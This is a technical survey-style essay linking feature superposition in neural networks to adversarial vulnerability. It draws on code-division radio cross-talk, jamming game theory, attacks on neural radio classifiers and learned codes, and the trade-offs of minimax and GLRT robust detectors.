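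An opponent who can change all 99 other features needs to change each by only about 5%. The combined change has length 0.5, half the length needed to turn on the imitated feature directly. In general the required length is 1/√(n/m − 1), so the opponent's advantage grows with the number of features per dimension, even though the individual overlaps hardly grow. If the directions reach the Welch limit and the opponent makes each change proportional to the overlap, the 99 contributions add up to exactly vᵢ. The layer's activity is then the same as if the feature were present, so no check on that activity could reveal the imitation.

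This advantage depends on whether the budget limits changes to h or changes to the input. If an opponent could change h directly, imitating the feature would take a change of length 1 whether or not the directions overlap. Real opponents change pixels or words, so their gain from overlap depends on how easily those changes move each feature.

### Radio users who share a band

Radio engineers faced the same problem when they let many phones transmit in one band at the same time. In a code-division system each user has a code, a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, and sends it unchanged for a one and inverted for a zero. The base station receives the sum of all the signals and applies a matched filter for each code. With two users, the score for the first is

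A₁b₁ + ρA₂b₂ + noise,

where A is a user's amplitude at the base station, b is the bit (+1 or −1), and ρ is the overlap between the two codes.

Suppose ρ is 0.2. If the two signals arrive equally strong, the second user's signal shifts the first user's score by a fifth as much as the first user's own signal does. But if the second signal arrives more than five times as strong, its cross-talk outweighs the first user's signal. The base station then gets the first user's bit wrong whenever the two bits differ, which is half the time, even without noise. In open space, amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, so a second phone less than a fifth as far from the base station as the first can cause this. Engineers call it the near-far problem. Code-division mobile networks of the 1990s controlled it by adjusting each phone's power hundreds of times a second.

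A better receiver can remove the cross-talk instead. In 1986 Sergio Verdú derived the receiver that makes the fewest errors by deciding all the users' bits jointly. In its simplest form it compares the received signal with every possible combination of bits, and 100 users have about 10³⁰ combinations. In 1989 Ruxandra Lupas and Verdú analyzed the decorrelating receiver, which needs much less computation. It multiplies the list of matched-filter scores by R⁻¹, where R is the matrix of overlaps between the codes. For the two users above, it subtracts 0.2 times the second score from the first and divides the result by 0.96. The second user then has no effect on the first user's score, however strong the second signal is. This raises the noise variance by 4%, but with an overlap of 0.9 the variance would rise by a factor of 5.3.

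The matrix R has an inverse only if no code is a weighted sum of the others, so it has no inverse when there are more users than dimensions. With 100 users in 20 dimensions, no linear receiver can remove all the cross-talk. Verdú's joint receiver can sometimes still separate the users, because each bit has only two possible values.

Work on superposition usually draws on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) rather than multiuser radio, so the comparison with radio here is an analogy, not an established result. A feature corresponds to a user, its direction to a code, and its strength to an amplitude. A feature at five times the usual strength can then hide or imitate another feature that overlaps with it by only 0.2. A network with more features than dimensions cannot apply the decorrelating receiver, but most features are absent from most inputs, which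 is an advantage that radio systems often lack. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads any combination of k features needs a width that grows almost as k². Methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a width that grows only slightly faster than k.

### Toy networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked superposition to adversarial examples. In small networks, vulnerability to these examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

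Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this experiment. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them with ReLUs. To control superposition, they varied how often features occurred, from every input to one input in ten. The attack added a perturbation with a tenth of the average input's length, chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

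Making features rarer also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs while keeping the frequency of features the same. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice the average overlap of the one trained on the mixture. But the new networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the number of features per dimension does not fully explain robustness.

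The second experiment also fits the rival account, in which weak features cause the vulnerability. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained the same kind of network on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with a 30-fold difference in strength. Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every frequency tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two lowest frequencies. Under the stated settings, the attack was at least about five times as large as a weak feature at full strength, so it could easily erase one. Superposition may therefore have fallen because training removed features too weak to survive the attack, not because overlap itself caused the vulnerability.

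In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a toy classifier in which each input coordinate is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The correct answer can be recalculated after an attack, so a perturbation counts as adversarial only if it changes the network's answer but leaves the correct answer the same.

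They derive the attack that most increases the score of class k relative to class j. Let W be the matrix that maps inputs to the narrow layer, and let wⱼ and wₖ be the templates that read the two classes from it. The best attack points along

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

If another class overlaps with this difference, the attack also changes the evidence for that class. The attacks found by a standard search had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weak evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without overlap.

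The following comparison is more informative. It shows robust accuracy at an attack budget of 0.2.

| Narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes cannot explain the whole pattern, although adding classes might make the task harder even without overlap. Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that fooled it without also changing the correct answer.

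The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in the narrow layer together doesn't change their overlaps, so it doesn't change the best attack either. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes tended to occur together in a circular order set by the data, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

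### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. If an attack makes the classifier label a truck as a car, the overlaps between class templates predict which other scores should rise or fall. The researchers measured the correlation between the predicted and actual effects, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, 0.59 with 5, and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

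The correlations are high partly because, with only two dimensions, every class score is a function of the same two numbers, so anything that moves one score must move most of the others. The result shows that overlap influences an attack's side effects, but not that overlap made the attack possible. Ordinary CIFAR10 classifiers have at least one dimension per class before the final scores, and small perturbations still cause them to misclassify images. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary.

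A wide layer can still behave like a narrow one. In the same kind of network without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights concentrated the activity in fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large set of directions and reconstruct a layer's activity from a few of them at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activity more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But a network that stored fewer features could give the same result even if the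 remaining directions overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This fits an attack that works through many features at once, but an unusual input might activate more features for other reasons. Because they could not change superposition directly in a real network, they could not test whether it affects robustness there.

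Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that training on attacked images does not always reduce superposition. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity was spread. In small networks that told two classes apart, this training as much as doubled the number of features. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The deep-layer increase disappeared when the network had a quarter of its usual width.

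These networks became more robust while their effective number of features rose, which contradicts the simple prediction that robustness requires less superposition. The two ResNet results may still be compatible, because ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR10 and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks shift the effect toward fewer features. Both studies depend on sparse autoencoders, and Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts are useful for comparing networks but are not literal numbers of features.

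### Mixed neurons and overlapping directions

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things even if no feature directions overlap. Researchers often cite such neurons as evidence of superposition, including one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, yet templates matched to the two directions can separate them without cross-talk.

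Recent evidence suggests that neurons mix unrelated concepts much less than researchers had assumed. Cammarata (October 2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job.

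*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, but contributes the name John in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

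These findings mostly concern single neurons and do not rule out overlapping directions. In a language model, each neuron adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, in its own direction. Neurons usually far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so their output directions must overlap even if every neuron has exactly one job. The same applies to the templates that score possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the root-mean-square overlap between those templates is at least 0.015.

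Cammarata also disputes superposition itself, at least in InceptionV1. The circuit that first suggested it seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now finds that nothing later in the network uses that combination. Later improvements to the architecture made nearly all neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. Smaller versions learned broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones. These findings challenge the idea that networks pack features together arbitrarily. Related features can still overlap. In Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, the template for cats lies close to the one for dogs.

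The amount of cross-talk also depends on how many neurons are active at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They add that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

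Such averages show that strong activations account for most of the effect on ordinary text, but they don't rule out harm from weak activations under attack. An attacker who can coordinate 99 features at 5% strength can use them to imitate a missing feature.

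## What jamming theory says about attackers

Most of the attacks described so far assume an opponent who knows the detector's template, but real opponents may know much less. Engineers who protect radar and radio links have studied how much this knowledge matters, usually as a game in which a receiver and a jammer with limited power each choose a strategy. The form of the worst jamming depends mainly on what the jammer knows.

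### Masking and deception

Masking hides a signal under noise, and the jammer only needs to know roughly which frequencies the radar uses. Suppose a radar is allowed one false alarm per million empty returns, which puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the noise mean. If jamming doubles the standard deviation of the noise and the threshold doesn't change, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.9%, almost 9,000 times the limit.

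Radars therefore measure the noise in neighboring patches of range and adjust the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate constant. Liu and colleagues treat this as a requirement for any practical detector. Raising the threshold makes the radar miss more targets. In this example the threshold doubles, and an echo that the radar used to detect 99% of the time now triggers an alarm only 11% of the time.

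Deceptive jamming imitates the signal a detector is looking for. For example, a jammer can record a radar's pulse and send back delayed copies, which look like aircraft at false distances. *Signal Detection Games with Power Constraints* treats this as a game between the designer of a detector and the designer of a fake signal. The payoff is the detector's error probability, and a power limit keeps the fake from being an exact copy. The paper solves the game separately for limits on peak power, expected power, and time-averaged power.

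### Processing gain

Spreading a radio signal can greatly increase the power a jammer needs to mask it. Suppose a transmitter spreads each bit over 1,000 short pulses whose signs follow a code, as in the code-division systems described earlier. In the receiver's matched filter, the signal's contributions all add, so its amplitude grows 1,000-fold. A jammer's random noise mostly cancels, so its amplitude grows only about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000. The ratio of signal power to jamming power therefore improves by a factor of 1,000, a factor engineers call the processing gain.

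With this gain, a link can still work against a jammer with 100 times the signal's power. In the receiver's sum, the signal is still 3.2 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the receiver gets only 0.08% of the bits wrong. *Spread spectrum communication in jamming* (1983) presents spreading as the communicator's strategy in a minimax game against the jammer.

A jammer who knows the code and the timing gets the same gain as the transmitter. This jammer could cancel the signal by sending an inverted copy with 1% of the power that the noise jammer used. *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026) models such a contest as a game in which both sides choose waveforms and the payoff is the output that the jammer's waveform produces in the receiver's matched filter. The interference is strong when the two waveforms align in phase.

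Processing gain is the √d gap between random and aligned perturbations, expressed in power instead of amplitude. Radio engineers use this gap for protection by keeping the template secret, but an adversarial attacker who knows the template can exploit the gap by aligning the perturbation with it.

### Jamming a matched filter

*Minimax Strategies for Matched-Filter Detection* (Turin, 1975) derived the best signal and the worst jamming for a matched-filter receiver. *Signal detection under noise interference in a game situation* (Zetterberg, 1962) had studied a similar game, in which one player chooses the filter and the other distributes a fixed amount of noise power over frequency. The payoff is the signal-to-noise ratio.

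The solution is easy to derive if the noise in different frequency bands is independent. Let sᵢ be the signal's amplitude in band i and nᵢ the noise power there. The best filter achieves

d′² = Σ sᵢ²/nᵢ.

The jammer wants to minimize this sum while keeping Σ nᵢ fixed. Shifting power from one band to another stops helping when sᵢ²/nᵢ² is the same in every band, so the worst noise has nᵢ proportional to |sᵢ|. Kassam and Poor (1984), in *Robust Techniques for Signal Processing*, describe the same result when the noise spectrum must stay between known bounds, with the worst noise following the shape of the signal's spectrum as closely as the bounds allow.

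For the earlier signal (4, 2, −2, 1), white noise with a total power of 16 gave a d′ of 2.50. The worst distribution of the same power lowers it to 2.25. A transmitter that can choose the signal can avoid this loss by spreading it evenly over the four bands, since the worst noise is then white.

The jammer can do more damage to a receiver that sticks to the template (4, 2, −2, 1) by putting all the noise into the first band, which lowers d′ to 1.56. But if the receiver finds out, it can ignore that band and read the signal from the other three without noise. With the template (1, 1, −1, 1), the output noise depends only on the total noise power. Its d′ is therefore 2.25 however the jammer distributes that power, and neither side gains by learning what the other has chosen.

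### When noise is the worst attack

The jammer in the previous game could choose only the noise spectrum. Weiss and Schwartz (1985), in *On Optimal Minimax Jamming and Detection of Radar Signals*, let the jammer choose almost any kind of noise within a power limit. The receiver maximizes the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and knows what the jammer is doing, but not vice versa. As the number of samples grows, the worst jamming is Gaussian noise, whatever the echo's strength or probability distribution.

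Any other noise has a structure that the receiver can use. In an extreme case, a jammer sends only the values 1 and −1. An echo that adds 0.1 would turn these into 1.1 and −0.9, so a receiver could recognize it from one sample. More generally, for a weak constant signal s in N independent samples, the best possible detector has

d′² ≈ N s² I,

where I is the Fisher information of the noise, a measure of how much its probability density changes when one shifts it slightly. Among all distributions with variance σ², the Gaussian has the lowest value, 1/σ². Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, has 2/σ², so a jammer using it would need twice the power to do the same damage.

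The matched filter is the best detector in white Gaussian noise, so a receiver that uses one is already prepared for a jammer who knows only the power limit.

The message can also affect whether Gaussian noise is the worst. In games where the receiver estimates a transmitted number, the worst noise is the kind that makes the receiver's best estimate a linear function of what it receives, when such noise exists. For a Gaussian message on a Gaussian channel, that noise is Gaussian. *On Optimal Jamming Over an Additive Noise Channel* (2013) describes the cases where no such noise exists as an open problem.

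El-Geresy and Gündüz (2025), in *Adversarial Jamming for Autoencoder Distribution Matching*, had neural networks play this game. One network compressed images, and its output jammed two others that were sending Gaussian numbers. The first network had to preserve the images while disrupting the transmission as much as possible. Its output moved toward independent Gaussian variables, as the theory predicts, though some correlation remained on photographs.

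### A jammer who listens

*A Complete Characterization of Minimax and Maximin Encoder-Decoder Policies for Communication Channels* (Basar and Wu, 1985) shows how the solution changes when the jammer has more information. The message is a Gaussian number with variance 1. The transmitter encodes it with average power up to c², the jammer adds a signal with average power up to k², and the channel adds Gaussian noise of variance φ. The payoff is the mean squared error of the receiver's estimate, which is 1 if the receiver learns nothing.

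A jammer with no information about the transmitted signal can do no better than independent Gaussian noise. The error is then

(k² + φ) / (c² + k² + φ).

Basar and Wu restate an earlier result about a jammer who taps the transmitter's output. If k is at least c, this jammer can send an exact negative of the signal and raise the error to 1. If k is smaller than c, the jammer can subtract only part of the signal. When k² + φ is at most ck, the most damaging attack subtracts the fraction (k² + φ)/c² of the signal and uses the remaining power for independent Gaussian noise. The error then equals that fraction. When k² + φ exceeds ck, the jammer should use all its power for subtraction.

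The next table uses a transmitter power of 4 and a channel noise of 0.25.

| Jammer power | Error, independent noise | Error, jammer taps the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

At a power of 1, the tapping jammer uses 39% of its power to subtract signal and the rest to make noise. If it used all its power to subtract signal, the error would be only 0.20, less than noise alone would produce, because the receiver could amplify the remaining signal.

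Basar and Wu then consider a jammer who knows the message but not the transmitted signal. The transmitter flips the signal's sign at random and tells the receiver, but not the jammer, whether it has done so. A jammer who tries to subtract the message therefore adds to the signal half the time. The worst jamming is again uncorrelated with the message, and the error returns to its value in the middle column, so one secret bit per message makes the jammer's knowledge useless. Basar and Wu mention a referee's remark that the arrangement resembles practical anti-jamming systems.

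Without the secret sign, the outcome depends on who must commit to a strategy first. If the transmitter and receiver commit first, the error is as high as if the jammer had tapped the signal. If the jammer commits first, the error is no higher than with independent noise. The developer of a neural network is usually in the weaker position of committing first, because attackers can study the network after its weights are fixed.

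Extra information does not always help the jammer. In *Writing on a Dirty Paper in the presence of Jamming* (2014), the jammer knows the interference already present on the channel, but the most damaging jamming is still white Gaussian noise independent of that interference. A receiver that knew the interference could cancel any jamming that depended on it.

### What an attacker knows about a learned model

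These games suggest the following correspondence between jammers and attackers of learned models.

| What the opponent knows | Radio jammer | Attacker of a learned model | Form of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the limit on the attack's size | Knows the frequency band | Knows the input format | Random noise |
| The template, but not the input | Knows the code and timing | Has the weights | One fixed perturbation for all inputs |
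| The template and the input | Also taps the signal | Has the weights and sees the input | A new perturbation for each input |

A fixed perturbation shifts a two-class linear detector's scores for both classes in the same direction, so it increases one kind of error but reduces the other. *On Strategic Multi-Antenna Jamming in Centralized Detection Networks* (2016) analyzes a jammer with limited total power attacking a threshold test. If the threshold is fixed, the jammer does the most damage by putting all its power along the detector's weights. But a receiver that knows the resulting shift can move its threshold by the same amount, which restores the error rate it would have without a jammer.

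If the attacker also knows which class the input belongs to, they can push inputs from each class toward the other, and no single threshold corrects this. Puranik and colleagues showed that also seeing the noise in the input doesn't help the attacker against a linear detector. It can help against a deep network, where the template changes with the input.

Keeping the weights private does not necessarily hide the template. If a linear detector has d inputs and returns scores, an attacker can calculate every weight and the bias from d + 1 well-chosen queries. The same method applied to a ReLU network gives the template for one region of input space, which is enough to design a small perturbation that stays within that region.

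### Secret codes and public data

An attacker who can't query the model may still be able to build a substitute. If the substitute's template has a cosine of ρ with the target's, a perturbation along it moves the target's score ρ times as far as a perfectly aligned perturbation of the same length. It must therefore be 1/ρ times as long to have the same effect. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the target's template, so even a poor substitute with a cosine of 0.2 is 20 times as effective as random noise.

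In the earlier example with 10,000 weak coordinates, the signal μ had length 4, and the noise had a standard deviation σ of 1 in each of the d coordinates. An attacker can estimate μ by averaging n labeled examples, after reversing the signs of those from the second class. The estimate typically has a cosine of about

‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + dσ²/n)

with the true template. With 1,000 examples the cosine is 0.78, and the perturbation that reduces the detector to guessing grows from length 4 to 5.1. With 100 examples the length is about 11. The noise in a typical input has length 100, so even the second attack is small by comparison.

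The developer of an image classifier could choose a less obvious template, but no template can recover a signal that the attacker has erased. Radio operators can protect a link by changing the signal itself along with the receiver's template, but the developer can't change what dogs look like.

The developer also cannot easily copy Basar and Wu's random sign. A radio transmitter applies the sign before the jammer acts, but a classifier receives its input after the attacker has changed it, so flipping the input's sign would flip the signal and the perturbation together.

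This account fits the earlier finding that perturbations transfer best between networks that have learned similar features. Perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network are the exception, and keeping the weights secret provides some protection against them.

### Jamming a network that classifies radio signals

Adversarial perturbations and ordinary jamming can be compared directly in radio, because both add power to the same signal. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a convolutional network that identifies a signal's modulation, the way it encodes data in a radio wave. The network was trained on half of a public dataset of 220,000 samples, which covers 11 modulations at 20 noise levels. Each sample consists of 256 numbers.

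The attack on individual inputs computed the gradient toward each wrong class, searched along it for the shortest step that changed the network's answer, and used the class that needed the least power. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise already in the signal, the network misclassified every input at all three signal-to-noise ratios plotted. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise power or less still reduced accuracy considerably.

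A real attacker would rarely know the exact signal in advance, so Sadeghi and Larsson also built a single perturbation for all inputs. They collected the gradient directions for a random set of inputs and used their first principal component, the direction they had most in common. At a tenth of the signal's power, or 10 decibels (dB) below it, this perturbation cut the network's accuracy in half. Gaussian jamming of the same power reduced accuracy far less.

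They then built the perturbation using a substitute, a fully connected network with a quite different design, and shifted the perturbation in time by a random amount. It was nearly as effective as the original. This transfer is expected if both networks learned similar templates. The tolerance to shifts is more surprising, because shifting a noise-like pattern by even one sample usually leaves it almost perpendicular to the original. The perturbation may have relied on a property that a shift doesn't change, such as its power at certain frequencies, but the paper does not test this.

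Some of the errors may not be caused by flaws in the network. Two of the modulations, 16-QAM and 64-QAM, encode data as points on grids of 16 and 64 combinations of amplitude and phase. Moving every 16-QAM point to the nearest 64-QAM point takes a perturbation about 14 dB below the signal. A perturbation 10 dB below the signal is stronger than that, so an attacker who knew the input could use it to make one modulation look much like the other even to an ideal classifier. Comparing the network with a hand-designed detector would show how much of the damage is specific to learning.

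### A learned code against a classical one

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) made such a comparison for a different task. They trained a transmitter and a receiver together, as two halves of one neural network, to send four bits in seven uses of a channel. The classical alternative was the Hamming (7,4) code, which turns four bits into seven. Each of the seven is sent as +1 or −1, and the receiver picks the most likely codeword. Without interference, the two systems have about the same error rate.

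The attack was a fixed perturbation with a quarter of the signal's power (6 dB below it). It was built on one learned system and used, after a random time shift, against another with a different design. It caused more errors in the target system than Gaussian jamming of equal power, while the classical system had about the same error rate under both. The classical system also made fewer errors than the learned one under Gaussian jamming. In tests on a fully connected version of the learned system, even weak perturbations raised the error rate by orders of magnitude.

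The comparison favors the classical code in one respect, because the attacker designed the perturbation for a neural network. But the geometry of the Hamming code suggests that a fixed perturbation would have little advantage over noise even if the attacker had designed it for this code. Any two codewords differ in at least three positions, so the nearest decision boundary is √3, or about 1.73, from a codeword, while the perturbation has length 1.32. The following table gives approximate error rates for channel noise with a standard deviation of 0.42 in each position.

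| Interference with a quarter of the signal's power | Messages decoded wrongly |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| Gaussian noise in both components of the wave | 0.6% |
| Fixed perturbation of three positions | 2.5% |
| Gaussian noise only in the component that carries the bits | 3% |
| Perturbation chosen for the message being sent | 17% |

A radio wave has two independent components, and the classical system uses only one. A jammer who knows this does about as well with noise as with a fixed perturbation. The fixed perturbation pushes three positions, but all three pushes are harmful for only two of the 16 codewords. For the others, at least one push helps the receiver. An attacker who knows the message can choose pushes that are all harmful, and then the classical code is vulnerable too. A learned code need not have this symmetry, which may be why a fixed perturbation does more damage to it.

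Later studies have found stronger attacks on learned codes. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) trained a neural network to generate the perturbations. These perturbations caused more errors than earlier attacks and Gaussian jamming did on three simulated channels, including one that models a high-speed railway.

Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, searched for perturbations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. When the attacker had full access to a system that sends four bits in seven channel uses, a perturbation 2 dB below the signal caused errors in about 20% of messages, compared with about 0.9% for Gaussian jamming. At 6 dB below the signal, the rates for a system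 that sends three bits in five uses were about 0.1% and 0.001%.

In a test of transfer, a perturbation built on one learned system was used unchanged on four others. Error rates rose from about 2.5% with no attack to between 7.4% and 8.7%. The convolutional system, whose design differed most from the original, had the highest rate. Noise of equal power would also have caused some of this increase.

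Using several substitutes made the transferred attack stronger. On a channel with very little noise, the error rate was 0.05% with four substitutes and 1.4% with ten, but it was no higher with fourteen. This would be expected if each substitute's perturbation combines a shared direction with an independent component. If each perturbation has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction, the average of four has a cosine of 0.76 with that direction, the average of ten 0.88, and the average of fourteen 0.91.

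With fourteen substitutes, the new method and the transfer attack from 2019 both caused errors in about 12% of messages at a moderate noise level. The new method did better when there was more noise (29% against 25%) or very little (1.2% against 0.6%). In simulations with fading, timing errors and frequency errors, the transferred perturbations still raised the error rate, but by less when the signals lost more power on the way to the receiver. The study did not include over-the-air transmission, where an attacker would have to estimate the channel and might get the phase wrong.

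## What a detector built for the worst case gives up

A designer who knows the attack budget can choose the minimax detector, which has the lowest error under the worst attack within that budget. It usually makes more errors than the matched filter when nobody attacks. It also needs more training data and can do badly against attacks the designer did not plan for.

### Clipping outliers

In 1965 Peter Huber published a minimax test for data in which each sample comes from the assumed distribution with probability 1 − q and from an arbitrary one with a small probability q. The test computes the likelihood ratio of each sample, clips it to a fixed range, and multiplies the clipped values. Huber proved that the test is minimax for any finite number of samples, whereas the known minimax tests for some other kinds of uncertainty usually work only for a single sample (Gül, 2026, *Asymptotically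 Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*).

Suppose a detector adds up 100 samples and uses the sign of the sum to choose between two classes. The samples have a mean of 0.4 in one class and −0.4 in the other, with a noise standard deviation of 1, so the error rate is 0.003%. If a faulty sensor replaces one sample from the first class with −60, the sum is negative 98% of the time. For these Gaussian classes, clipping the likelihood ratio is equivalent to clipping the samples. With limits of ±2, the faulty sample can subtract only 2 from the sum, and the error rate with the fault is about 0.01%.

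Clipping does not help against an opponent who moves every sample 0.4 toward the other class, because both classes then have a mean of zero and hardly any sample is large enough to clip.

Puranik and colleagues say the difference arises because classical robust tests typically treat outliers as noise unrelated to the true class, while an attacker chooses the perturbation based on that class. But Huber's worst case can also differ between the classes, so the form of the limit on the interference matters at least as much. Huber's limit allows huge changes to a few randomly chosen samples, whereas an l-infinity budget allows a small change to every sample.

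### Dropping what the opponent can erase

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the minimax detector for two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. The argument is short for white noise of standard deviation σ and an l-infinity budget of ε.

Whatever the detector, the opponent can shift every input from the first class by −z and every input from the second by z, as long as no coordinate of z exceeds ε. The class means become ±(μ − z), and no detector can then have an error rate below Q(‖μ − z‖/σ). To make μ − z as short as possible, the opponent moves each coordinate of μ toward zero by ε, or all the way to zero if it is smaller than ε. This leaves g(μ), where the function

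g(x) = sign(x) · max(0, |x| − ε)

acts on each coordinate separately.

Suppose the detector uses the template w = g(μ). The worst attack lowers its mean score by ε‖w‖₁. Wherever wᵢ is not zero, |μᵢ| − ε equals |wᵢ|, so the mean score under attack is the sum of the wᵢ², or ‖w‖². The noise in the score has standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the error rate is Q(‖w‖/σ). This equals the lower limit for all detectors, so no detector does better in the worst case.

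The minimax detector therefore ignores every coordinate weaker than the budget and reduces the other weights by ε.

### Estimating the attack instead

The minimax rule assumes that the opponent always uses the whole budget. Puranik and colleagues propose a GLRT, like Kelly's radar test, but with the perturbation as the unknown quantity. For each class k, it finds the allowed perturbation that best explains the difference between the input x and the class mean μₖ. The best estimate is that difference with each coordinate clipped to ±ε, which leaves g(x − μₖ) unexplained. The test then picks the class with the smallest cost

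Cₖ = ‖g(x − μₖ)‖².

In one of their examples, inputs have ten coordinates, and the first class has a mean of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the other nine. The attack budget is 1 per coordinate, so a full-strength attack turns a noise-free input from this class into (1, −0.5, …, −0.5).

The matched filter misclassifies this input, giving it a score of 2 − 9 × 0.25 = −0.25. The minimax template is (1, 0, …, 0), which gives a score of 1 and the correct class. The GLRT is also correct. The input differs from the true class mean by exactly −1 in every coordinate, and an allowed perturbation can account for all of that difference, so the penalty for the true class is 0. The input differs from the other mean by (3, 0, …, 0). Applying g reduces the 3 to 2, so the penalty for the other class is 4, and the GLRT chooses the class with the smaller penalty.

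Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Classification Based on GLRT*, simulated a harder case with 20 coordinates. Two have a mean of 1.1 and 18 have a mean of 0.9, just below the budget of 1. Under weak attacks, the GLRT made fewer errors than the minimax detector. The table gives calculated error rates for both examples, with approximate values for the GLRT. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first example and 1 in the second.

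| Example | Actual shift per coordinate | Matched filter | Minimax | GLRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 coordinates | 0 | under 0.0001% | 0.003% | under 0.003% |
| 10 coordinates | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 coordinates | 1 | 58% | 2.3% | 9% |
| 20 coordinates | 0 | 0.002% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 20 coordinates | 0.5 | 2.9% | 20% | 4% |
| 20 coordinates | 1 | 63% | 44% | 61% |

In the 20-coordinate example, the minimax detector discards 18 coordinates that an attack of 0.5 could not erase. It gains little by doing so, because a full-strength attack leaves only 0.1 in each of the other two. The GLRT keeps using the weak coordinates, which helps when the attack is smaller than the signal in them. At full strength, those coordinates become noise that favors the wrong class, and the GLRT does worse than guessing. The matched filter, which has no defense, performs best of the three against an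 attack of 0.5.

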